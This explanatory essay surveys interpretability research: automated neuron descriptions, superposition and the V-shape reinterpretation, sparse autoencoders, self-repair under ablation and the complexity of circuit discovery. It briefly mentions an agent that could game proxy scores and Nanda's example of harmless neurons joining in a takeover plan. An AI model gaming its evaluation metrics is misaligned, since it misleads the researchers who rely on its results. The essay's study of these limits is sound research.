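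Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test how units affect the model's answers. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a group of units carries the year, then giving those units the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers chose units whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept, starting with the highest-scoring ones. On most tasks, patching them worked about as well as patching random units. Patching worked far better when the researchers chose units by directly measuring how closely their activations followed the concept, so the patched layers did contain the information, but the descriptions were little help in finding it. The researchers found no task on which patching a single unit was enough, so individual units may also be the wrong parts to describe.

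### Descriptions for millions of features

Many researchers have since moved from units to features, which they find with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large list. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of features scored much higher than those of units. But one model can have millions of features, so the cost of each description matters more.

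The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, or 13 cents each. Its own software could describe them for $1,300 with an openly available model, or less than a tenth of a cent each. Paulo and colleagues later estimated that writing the descriptions alone costs $200 per million.

Scoring descriptions now costs more than writing them. In a test called detection, a language model reads a description and decides which of a set of excerpts activate the feature. With 100 excerpts per feature, this would cost $5,880 per million features, about 30 times as much as writing the descriptions. The original method, which predicts an activation for every token, would cost at least $36,000 with the same model. Detection is cheaper because the model only answers yes or no for each excerpt. Detection also penalises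 descriptions that are too broad, because the set includes excerpts that do not activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues also developed a way to score descriptions of a feature's effects. They strengthened the feature while the model generated text, then measured whether that text made the description easier to guess. The text that activated one feature had no simple description, but strengthening that feature made the model produce words related to reputation. Features that scored badly on what activated them tended to score slightly better on their effects, so a low score for a description of what activates a feature may mean only that the feature is easier to describe by its effects.

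These scores are less stable than they look. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. In the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of excerpts accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores based on predicted activations. The average score barely changed between draws of excerpts, but the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested, but its top ten changed in the same way. Automatic scores may therefore be good enough to estimate how well a method works on average, but a researcher who uses them to pick the best-described features for further study may be picking features that scored well by chance.

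### An agent that makes its own test images

A fixed collection of text or images may not contain the example that would show a description is wrong. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, an agent built at MIT that can make such an example. MAIA studies networks that process images. It runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and writes short programs that call a set of tools.

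MAIA often starts by retrieving the 15 photographs that activate a unit most. It then forms a hypothesis and tests it with generated or edited images. If a unit seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, then replace the tie with a plain shirt and see whether the activation falls. It can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't been given the hypothesis, to describe what the images have in common. MAIA repeats this process until it settles on a description. It therefore automates designing experiments and revising hypotheses, as well as the steps that OpenAI's method covered, though people still choose which unit to study.

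MAIA generated descriptions of 100 units in each of three networks. To test each description, GPT-4 used it to propose images that should or should not excite the unit, and software measured the actual activations. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a unit in a single pass. They often did as well as descriptions by human experts who had the same tools.

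In a second test, the researchers knew the right answers because they had built 85 artificial units to respond to chosen concepts, such as stripes, or a dog only when a leash was also present. Human judges saw the right answer and two descriptions, and picked the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time and to an expert's 53 per cent. The concepts had to be simple enough for image-recognition software to detect, so real units may be harder to describe.

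MAIA's results also helped to improve an image classifier, in a test that no language model judged. The researchers took a network trained on computer-generated pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appeared against a particular background, and asked MAIA which of 50 units responded to a breed whatever the background. MAIA chose 22, and a classifier that used only those units identified 84 per cent of dogs in new pictures with different backgrounds, compared with 73 per cent for the original network and 76 per cent for 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method.

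MAIA still needed supervision. It sometimes looked only for evidence that favoured its hypothesis, or drew conclusions from too few images. Its image tools also sometimes failed to produce the images it requested, and its descriptions improved with a better image generator.

### Agents that choose features and revise descriptions

*SAGE* (2025) applied this kind of loop to the features of language models, using separate models to propose descriptions, write test text, analyse activations and decide what to revise. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) added a second loop that looks for features worth describing.

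Their explaining loop starts with a description and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs these prompts through the model and ranks competing descriptions on seven measures, including detection and the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts. It then revises the description to improve the weakest results.

In the main trial, the system compared a single-pass description with those from up to four rounds of revision. A revised description ranked first for 64 per cent of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando regard this as a consistent improvement, but it is weak evidence that revision helps, because up to four revised descriptions were competing against one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would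 rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. Claude's result is only two features better than that, Gemini's is about the same and GPT-4o mini's is worse.

Individual cases are more persuasive. The single-pass description of one feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but missed that the text was in informal French. The system identified the French, and prompts that fit its best description activated the feature far more strongly than control prompts did. But another revised description with almost the same wording failed the same test on its own prompts. Two dozen prompts may be too few to judge a description reliably.

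With GPT-4o mini, a single-pass description cost 0.02 cents and took 7 seconds, while the full loop took 13 calls to the model, 0.6 cents and nearly three minutes. At those rates, describing the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $6,000 with single passes or $180,000 with the full loop. Running in parallel, 1,000 copies could finish the full loop in two months. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, would cost about 12 cents a feature.

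The other loop starts from a request such as "find features related to Spanish". It compares activations across groups of prompts, keeps features that respond much more to one group, and has a language model screen the candidates. The system can also test a feature's effect on the output, but by default it doesn't use this test to rank descriptions. When it strengthened one Spanish feature, the model's continuation of "Hello, my name is" changed from one about Michael at the University of Iowa to one about Carlos at the University of Costa Rica.

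Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried this loop on a network built with sparse connections to make it easier to understand. People had spent about a day analysing how the network closes quotation marks in computer code, and had identified four important units. The agent found two of them in under two minutes. It missed one that responds to both single and double quotation marks, because it was looking for units that distinguish between them. It also missed one whose role shows up in a different measurement. The researchers had supplied the categories of code to compare, including the two kinds of quotation mark, so people still helped choose the question.

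When several descriptions do about equally well, the system reports them all. For one feature, it reported both "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research. *NeuronScope* (2026) allows for several descriptions from the start. Its agents sort the text that activates a unit into groups and describe each group separately.

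## The cat-and-car neuron: units that respond to several things

Neuron 4e:55 in the image network InceptionV1 fires for the faces of cats and for the fronts of cars, so it seems to need more than one description. In 2020, Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues made it the best-known example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. They could record its response to any photograph and switch it off at will, but they still couldn't tell from a high activation whether the network had found a cat or a car. If most units were like this, an automated researcher that described them one at a time would learn little about what the network was doing.

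### Three concepts in two units

The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network gives each concept a pattern over many units, which lets it store more concepts than it has units. Suppose a network has only two units and has to recognise cats, cars and pianos.

| In the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Piano | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 |

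Both units are polysemantic, since unit 1 responds to cats and pianos and unit 2 to cars and pianos. A later layer can still tell the three concepts apart. To score a concept, it multiplies each unit's activation by the value in that concept's row and adds the products. A photograph of a piano scores (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.98 for "piano", and 0.7 for "cat" and for "car". If the later layer ignores scores below 0.9, it correctly identifies the object in every single-object photograph.

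A photograph of a cat beside a car scores 1 for "cat", 1 for "car" and 1.4 for "piano", so the network detects a piano that isn't there. If each object appears independently in 1 photograph in 100, a cat and a car appear together in only 1 in 10,000, so the network can represent a third concept and rarely make this mistake. If each appeared in half of all photographs, a quarter would contain both, and adding the third concept would probably do more harm than good. Superposition therefore works best for rare concepts. Adding more concepts also causes more confusion. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* fits five concepts into two units, and "dog" and "heart" together can then look like "apple".

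Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. A reader of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggested that a unit may also look polysemantic because the network uses a concept the researcher doesn't recognise. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics might look at a pattern that tracks entropy and see only unrelated examples.

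### Mixed selectivity in the monkey's prefrontal cortex

Brains have neurons that look similar. In the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and short-term memory, many neurons respond to combinations of several variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two of four objects, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. In some blocks of trials, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first (recognition). In others, it picked out the two objects from a set of three by looking at them in the right order (recall). The 12 possible ordered pairs and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions.

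The researchers altered the data so that no neuron's average response distinguished recall from recognition. A classifier using many neurons together could still identify which kind of test the monkey was doing, because neurons responded differently to particular combinations of objects and test. Anyone who examined the altered data one neuron at a time, averaging over the objects, would have concluded that the information was missing.

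Mixed responses may also help the animal compute. Suppose a monkey must look left if it saw a cup before a recognition test or a key before a recall test, and look right otherwise. Let *a* be 1 for the cup and 0 for the key, and let *r* be 1 for recall and 0 for recognition. A later neuron that signals "left" should fire when exactly one of them is 1. It can't do this by comparing a weighted sum of *a* and *r* with a threshold. The sums for the two "left" cases add up to the same number as the sums for the two "right" cases, so the "left" sums can't both be above the threshold while the "right" sums are both below it. But if the response of another neuron, *m*, is 1 for the cup with recall and 0 otherwise, then *a* + *r* − 2*m* is 1 in both "left" cases and 0 in both "right" cases.

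Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many ways a simple readout of this kind could divide the monkeys' conditions into two groups. The number was close to the maximum on correct trials and fell when the monkeys made mistakes, even though a classifier could still identify the objects from the neurons' activity. This suggests the monkeys relied on the mixed responses, though the recordings can't show that losing them caused the mistakes.

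Mixed selectivity and superposition both make a unit ambiguous when researchers read it on its own, but the mixing achieves different things. Superposition saves units, but the 237 recorded neurons already far outnumbered the 24 conditions. It also depends on concepts rarely occurring together, whereas every trial combined a pair of objects with a kind of test. If superposition causes the ambiguity, researchers lose nothing by rewriting the activations as a list of separate concepts. But if they replaced the mixed-selectivity neuron for "cup with recall" with one for "cup" and one for "recall", the later neuron could no longer choose correctly between left and right.

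### Sparse autoencoders and their failings

If superposition is common, researchers have to find the patterns before they can describe them. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, whose list of features is usually much longer than the list of units. For each input, it gives every feature a strength of zero or more, adds up the features' patterns in those proportions, and compares the total with the real activations. In a common version, training minimises

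‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

Here *x* is the list of real activations, *x̂* is the reconstruction and *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

In the two-unit example, activations of 0.7 and 0.7 could come from a piano at strength 1, or from a cat and a car at strength 0.7 each. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the autoencoder picks the piano. It also picks the piano for a photograph of a cat beside a car, because a piano at strength 1.43 has a lower total than a cat and a car at strength 1 each, which add up to 2. More complete access to the two units would not help, because their activations don't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

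Training an autoencoder requires recording a whole layer's activations on a huge number of inputs, which researchers can do in a network but not in a brain. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of the network that contains the cat-and-car neuron and found curve detectors that nobody had seen by examining single neurons.

Later results were less encouraging. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 survey of the field's techniques, reports that many features turned out to be vaguer than they first seemed. For example, a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. Using features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. Two autoencoders that start from different random values can also learn different features from the same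 network, and an autoencoder with a longer list of features can split one concept into several. Autoencoders even find describable features in untrained networks, whose weights are random.

A concept may also consist of more than one pattern. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, described newer methods that represent a rabbit in image models with a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. An ordinary autoencoder can only approximate this structure with a set of separate features.

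In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that a language model's own neurons described its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features did. Researchers had used autoencoders because they expected neurons to be much worse, so the result cast doubt on whether autoencoders were needed at all.

### The V shape

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, went further on 15 October 2026. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and others had misread the main evidence for superposition. He had looked hundreds of times at the images that excite 4e:55. When he asked what single thing they might have in common, he saw almost at once that it was a V shape.

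The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. The other V-shaped objects are useful evidence because a unit that merely combined cats with cars would not be expected to respond to a pool table. But if a cat's face excites the neuron far more than an equally sharp V elsewhere, "V shape" describes only part of what it responds to.

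One reinterpretation can't tell us about networks in general, but Cammarata has stronger evidence from training new ones. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He trained a version with later improvements to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, and judged that 99 to 100 per cent of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If networks combined unrelated concepts when they ran short of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

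For language models, he proposes that most remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds meanings during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last meanings look unrelated to anyone who sees only the finished neuron. In a large language model, Cammarata found another neuron that fired for "pr", for strings of encoded web addresses and for some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that both also involved "pr".

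An AI system could help with cases like this because it can read Bengali, decode a web address and look through thousands of excerpts that would bore a person. Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents testing many explanations of neurons. Agents could also re-examine every unit whenever someone thought of a new kind of explanation. Nobody noticed the V shape for years, though people could examine the whole network and a few minutes of testing would have supported that explanation. An agent could be biased, though, because it may have learned from the published literature that 4e:55 is a cat-and-car neuron.

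### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

Three figures from the essay and the press coverage have travelled together. They measure different things.

| Network and date | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% of neurons | Interpretable by the most generous measure of OpenAI's automated project |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% of a random sample of 500 | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90% of neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

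Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata reached the 70 per cent figure using modern AI tools. With 500 neurons, chance would shift the result by only about 4 percentage points in either direction. The network is the same one as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. A neuron can have one main meaning even if a written description predicts its activations badly, as GPT-4's descriptions usually did.

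Qwen3-32B is a much newer and larger model, and its figure is a share of poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range. A neuron that goes up for one concept and down for an unrelated one could count as two poles with one job each. Cammarata estimates that another 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the audit preliminary and says the shares depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as "one thing".

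*NeuronScope*, which uses a different standard, shows how much the standard matters. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of it split each neuron's responses into about five groups on average. Cammarata studied a different model, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but *NeuronScope* was built to separate meanings and Cammarata was looking for what unites them. *NeuronScope* might therefore treat "diy" and "do it yourself" as two meanings, while Cammarata's approach treats them as one.

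Neel Nanda objected to this looseness. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged the essay an important contribution but pointed out that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent was not a like-for-like comparison. Some OpenAI employees called the work historic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* later reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, which is relevant when weighing the praise.

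A language model can probably find a common theme in almost any set of examples. Researchers could make the test for "one meaning" stricter by also giving the model mixed examples from several randomly chosen neurons. If it finds a theme in these nearly as often as in examples from a single neuron, finding a theme is weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning. Researchers could also require the description to predict new activations, as Goodfire's technical follow-up did.

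### Testing the claim on a larger scale

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published that follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that activates only some of its blocks of units for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of these units' activations on every run, the model's error in predicting text (its loss) rose by only 2.9 per cent. A neuron therefore seems to affect the output mostly when its activation is unusually high or low, which is also when a short description fits best.

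Tigges and colleagues then looked at how each neuron interacts with the neurons before and after it, and grouped its uses by their role in the computation. Most neurons had a single use or one that mattered far more than the rest. Grouping uses this way is a better test than comparing the texts that activate a neuron, because two texts that look unrelated may lead to the same computation. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

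AI agents wrote the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a description that is much too broad will exclude most random text. Most of the judge's picks can also be wrong at this accuracy if few passages activate the neuron. Suppose the judge misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind of passage, and 1 passage in 100 strongly activates the neuron. Out of 10,000 passages, it will correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 495, so only 16 per cent of its picks will be right.

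The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, and the predictions replaced the real values. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. In the other, text written using the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An agent that can do this has learned something true about the neuron, but it may still have missed a rare second use, which neither test is designed to find.

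Support also came from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

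Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron that added one concept to one sentence and an unrelated concept to the next would not count. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a machine would not need a new dictionary for every layer.

AlexNet, an image network older than InceptionV1, looks less clean. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations based on single neurons in AlexNet captured less of what the network did, and were harder to understand, than explanations based on principal components, the patterns across many units that account for most of the variation in activations. Cammarata might blame AlexNet's old architecture, as he does for InceptionV1, but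 testing that would require retraining the network.

### Working unit by unit, or finding the units first

If Cammarata is right, automation becomes much simpler. The network already supplies the list of things to explain, everyone with a copy of the network has the same list, and thousands of agents can divide it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's full loop would cost 12 cents per description with GPT-5.4, so an agent could describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL for about $37,000.

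If superposition is common, a machine has to choose a set of features before it can describe any, and it has no easy way to check the choice. It can measure how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the activations and how few features it uses, but both measures are proxies. In the two-unit example, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly and uses fewer features by detecting the wrong object. An agent rewarded for these scores could keep improving them without getting closer to the concepts the network uses.

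A machine can start work before the dispute is settled. It can describe each neuron, test the description on new text, and use an autoencoder or another method where the description fails. Even Goodfire does not expect neurons to be enough for everything. Balsam thinks the ordinary blocks of units are already fairly tractable, but attention heads and the running list of numbers that every layer updates will need other tools.

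Nanda's deeper objection is that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless neuron can take part in something harmful. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs. Testing them all at 12 cents per pair would cost more than $5 billion, and testing groups of three would add to that. Agents would have to use the network's connections to decide which combinations to examine, and they could not rule out harm from the ones they skipped.

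## Functions spread over many parts, in mouse brains and language models

Combinations of parts matter for ordinary abilities too, because one function is often spread over many parts of a brain or network. Researchers who silence the parts one at a time can overlook all of them, even with complete access to a network, as with the two components that could each produce "Rome".

### A mouse's decision, recorded in 12 laboratories

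In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, set out to record activity across the mouse brain during one kind of decision. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to move the pattern to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The pattern was sometimes faint or missing, but for dozens of trials in a row it favoured one side four times out of five, so a mouse could also guess from recent experience. The mice chose correctly on 81 per cent of trials.

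The researchers inserted electrode probes 699 times and reached 279 brain areas. They report 621,733 neurons, but this count includes signals that mix several cells, and only 75,708 passed the tests for a well-isolated neuron. The main analyses use 62,857 of these, from 201 regions. Most recordings used two probes at once, so the map combines partial recordings from many brains.

The researchers trained simple decoders to predict whether the mouse would choose to turn the wheel left or right, using each region's activity in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved. This worked in parts of the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. In a stricter test that held the pattern and the recent odds constant, 4 per cent of neurons fired differently before left and right turns. Only 0.5 per cent fired differently depending on which side the pattern was on. The researchers could tell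 from almost any region's activity whether the mouse had just been rewarded for a correct answer, and activity in 163 of the 201 regions reflected the wheel's speed. Chang and colleagues, using larger probes, also decoded movements from more than 20 regions in mice trained to lick in complex sequences.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the behaviour can't depend on only a few brain systems. The recordings make this plausible but don't prove it, because a region's decision signals may just be copies of signals from another region. Some of the reward signals may reflect licking, since the mice licked when water arrived. Silencing experiments are also ambiguous. In earlier studies, silencing regions with clear decision signals sometimes changed behaviour little, but other regions may have made up for the loss, as they did in the mice without a visual cortex.

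### Self-repair in language models

After ablating one part of a language model, researchers can observe every other part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Hydra Effect* with Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's attention heads added directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced those heads' output with values from other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

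For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the preferred answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed. The fall should have been at least as large as that contribution, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late blocks of ordinary units, which normally lower the score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A layer that directly added 10 points would therefore seem, judged by ablation, to add only about 3.

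Other researchers had suggested that models learn to do this from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but this model was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after an ablation.

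Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of the repair to a normalisation step, which divides the activations by their overall size before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the remaining contributions have more effect on the scores. They doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a part of a network can seem to repair damage when it is only following its usual rule. Suppose one part adds 4 points to the right answer's score, and a later part always subtracts a quarter of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 3 points. If a researcher ablates the first part, the later part has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 3 points instead of 4. The 1-point difference looks like repair, but the later part's rule hasn't changed. Ahmad and colleagues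 call such a part a counterweight.

They tested this in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers turned the signal in these neurons down step by step, from its normal value to its opposite. Of 81 later components, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them counterweights, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped. This is good evidence for the explanation on one task with a one-word answer. But the researchers had selected components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

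*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, yet it has well-known backups, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't explain every case. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes another mechanism in GPT-2 small. One head lowers the score of a word the model is already about to predict. If a researcher ablates that head, the word stays likely, which triggers a second head in the next layer to lower its score.

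How we should interpret an ablation depends on the explanation. If the other part is a counterweight, the loss of 3 points is the first part's true net effect. But a part that has a backup may perform the whole function in the intact model even though removing it causes no loss.

### Hidden effects and unused signals

Suppose two parts, A and B, can affect a score of 4 points. What a researcher sees depends on how the parts work together:

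| | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The model needs both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The losses from single ablations add up to 0 in the first case and 8 in the second, so ablating parts one at a time can understate or overstate their combined effect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first kind from GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. Removing the three main attention heads that supply the right name lowers its lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from removing each head alone.

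*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found the opposite pattern. Ablating six important heads together had much less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The study interprets this as heads compensating for one another, but the result would be the same if the heads worked in sequence, each depending on the one before, because ablating any one of them would already block the whole sequence.

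Removing more parts of a network can even do less damage than removing fewer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) replaced the output of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with values from prompts containing other names, which lowered the right name's lead by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.7. An automated search that assumes damage grows with every part removed could therefore discard the wrong heads.

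Restoring parts one at a time can also miss what they do together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examined 54 sets of attention heads whose removal impaired a model's language. With a set removed, the models typically answered 4 of 15 test items correctly. Restoring the most helpful single head among those tested raised this to 5.5, while restoring the whole set raised it to 8.

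A readable signal can also make an unimportant part look important. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied a network trained on gene activity and ranked its 324 heads by how well they reflected known relationships between genes. Ablating the top-ranked heads did not harm the network's predictions, while ablating 20 random heads harmed them slightly. Some of the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied had output weights that clearly favoured words about truth, yet had no effect on the verdict in the intact model. Some choice signals in the mouse brain could likewise come from neurons that don't affect the choice. In an artificial network, a researcher can check each such part in seconds, though finding no effect may still mean that another part took over its function.

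### From 144 heads to every combination

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in all. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) removed each head in turn, and for 95 per cent of them, the model's ability to predict text barely changed. To find out which heads can compensate for the loss of others, researchers have to remove several at once. There are 10,296 possible pairs, 487,344 triples, and 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) subsets of any size.

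If one run takes a hundredth of a second, as in the comparison with the roundworm, a single processor would need the following times:

| Heads removed | Combinations | One sentence | 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 1.4 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Two | 10,296 | 1.7 minutes | 29 hours |
| Three | 487,344 | 81 minutes | 56 days |
| Four | 17,178,876 | 2 days | 5.4 years |
| Every subset | 2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10³³ years | 7 × 10³⁶ years |

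Testing every pair of attention heads is easy, and 100 processors could test every triple on 1,000 sentences in about 14 hours. But a computer 50 times as fast would only let a researcher test triples in the time pairs take now, and no foreseeable computer could test every subset. Heads are also fairly large parts, so a model has far fewer heads than neurons. One processor running at the same speed would take 15 years to test GPT-2 XL's 47 billion pairs of neurons on one sentence.

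Researchers could not feasibly test even every pair of regions in a mouse. The 201 regions in the brain-wide map form 20,100 pairs. If silencing each pair took one session, the experiment would take about 44 times as many sessions as the 459 used to make the map. Researchers would also have to show that silencing one region had not disturbed its neighbours.

Researchers can shorten the search by choosing which combinations to try. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 45 pairs among ten heads that earlier work had linked to the task with names. Some of those heads had almost no effect when patched alone but a considerable effect when patched in pairs.

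Gong and colleagues start with a known set of main heads and measure how much each remaining head matters before and after removing that set. A head that matters much more afterwards is probably a backup. With three main heads and 141 others, this takes 284 measurements instead of a search through every subset. When heads were ranked by this increase, a randomly chosen backup came above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they were ranked by the effect of removing each head alone. An agent could easily run this procedure, but it would first need to know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups.

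### When finding a circuit is intractable

An algorithm might avoid testing every subset, as algorithms do for many problems with a huge number of possible answers. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked when such an algorithm can exist. One problem they studied is finding the smallest set of units that still produces the network's answer to a given input when all other units are removed. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists think none exists.

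Finding the smallest set of units whose removal changes the answer is also NP-hard, and finding a small circuit that works for every possible input is harder still. Many of these problems stay hard even when the network is shallow, the circuit is small, or an approximate answer is enough. A related paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, uses such results to dispute the belief that full access to artificial networks makes them a shortcut to understanding the mind.

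Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier problems. One is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which gives the right answer and contains at least one part it needs to do so. Suppose GPT-2 small answers correctly with all 144 heads and wrongly with none. A researcher lists the heads in any order and removes the first 72. If the answer is still right, the researcher tries removing more heads, and if it is wrong, the researcher tries removing fewer. By halving the range each time, the researcher can find, in at most eight runs, a point where removing the next head on the list makes the answer wrong. The heads left just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit. Only that next head is sure to be necessary, and the circuit may contain dozens of others that do nothing.

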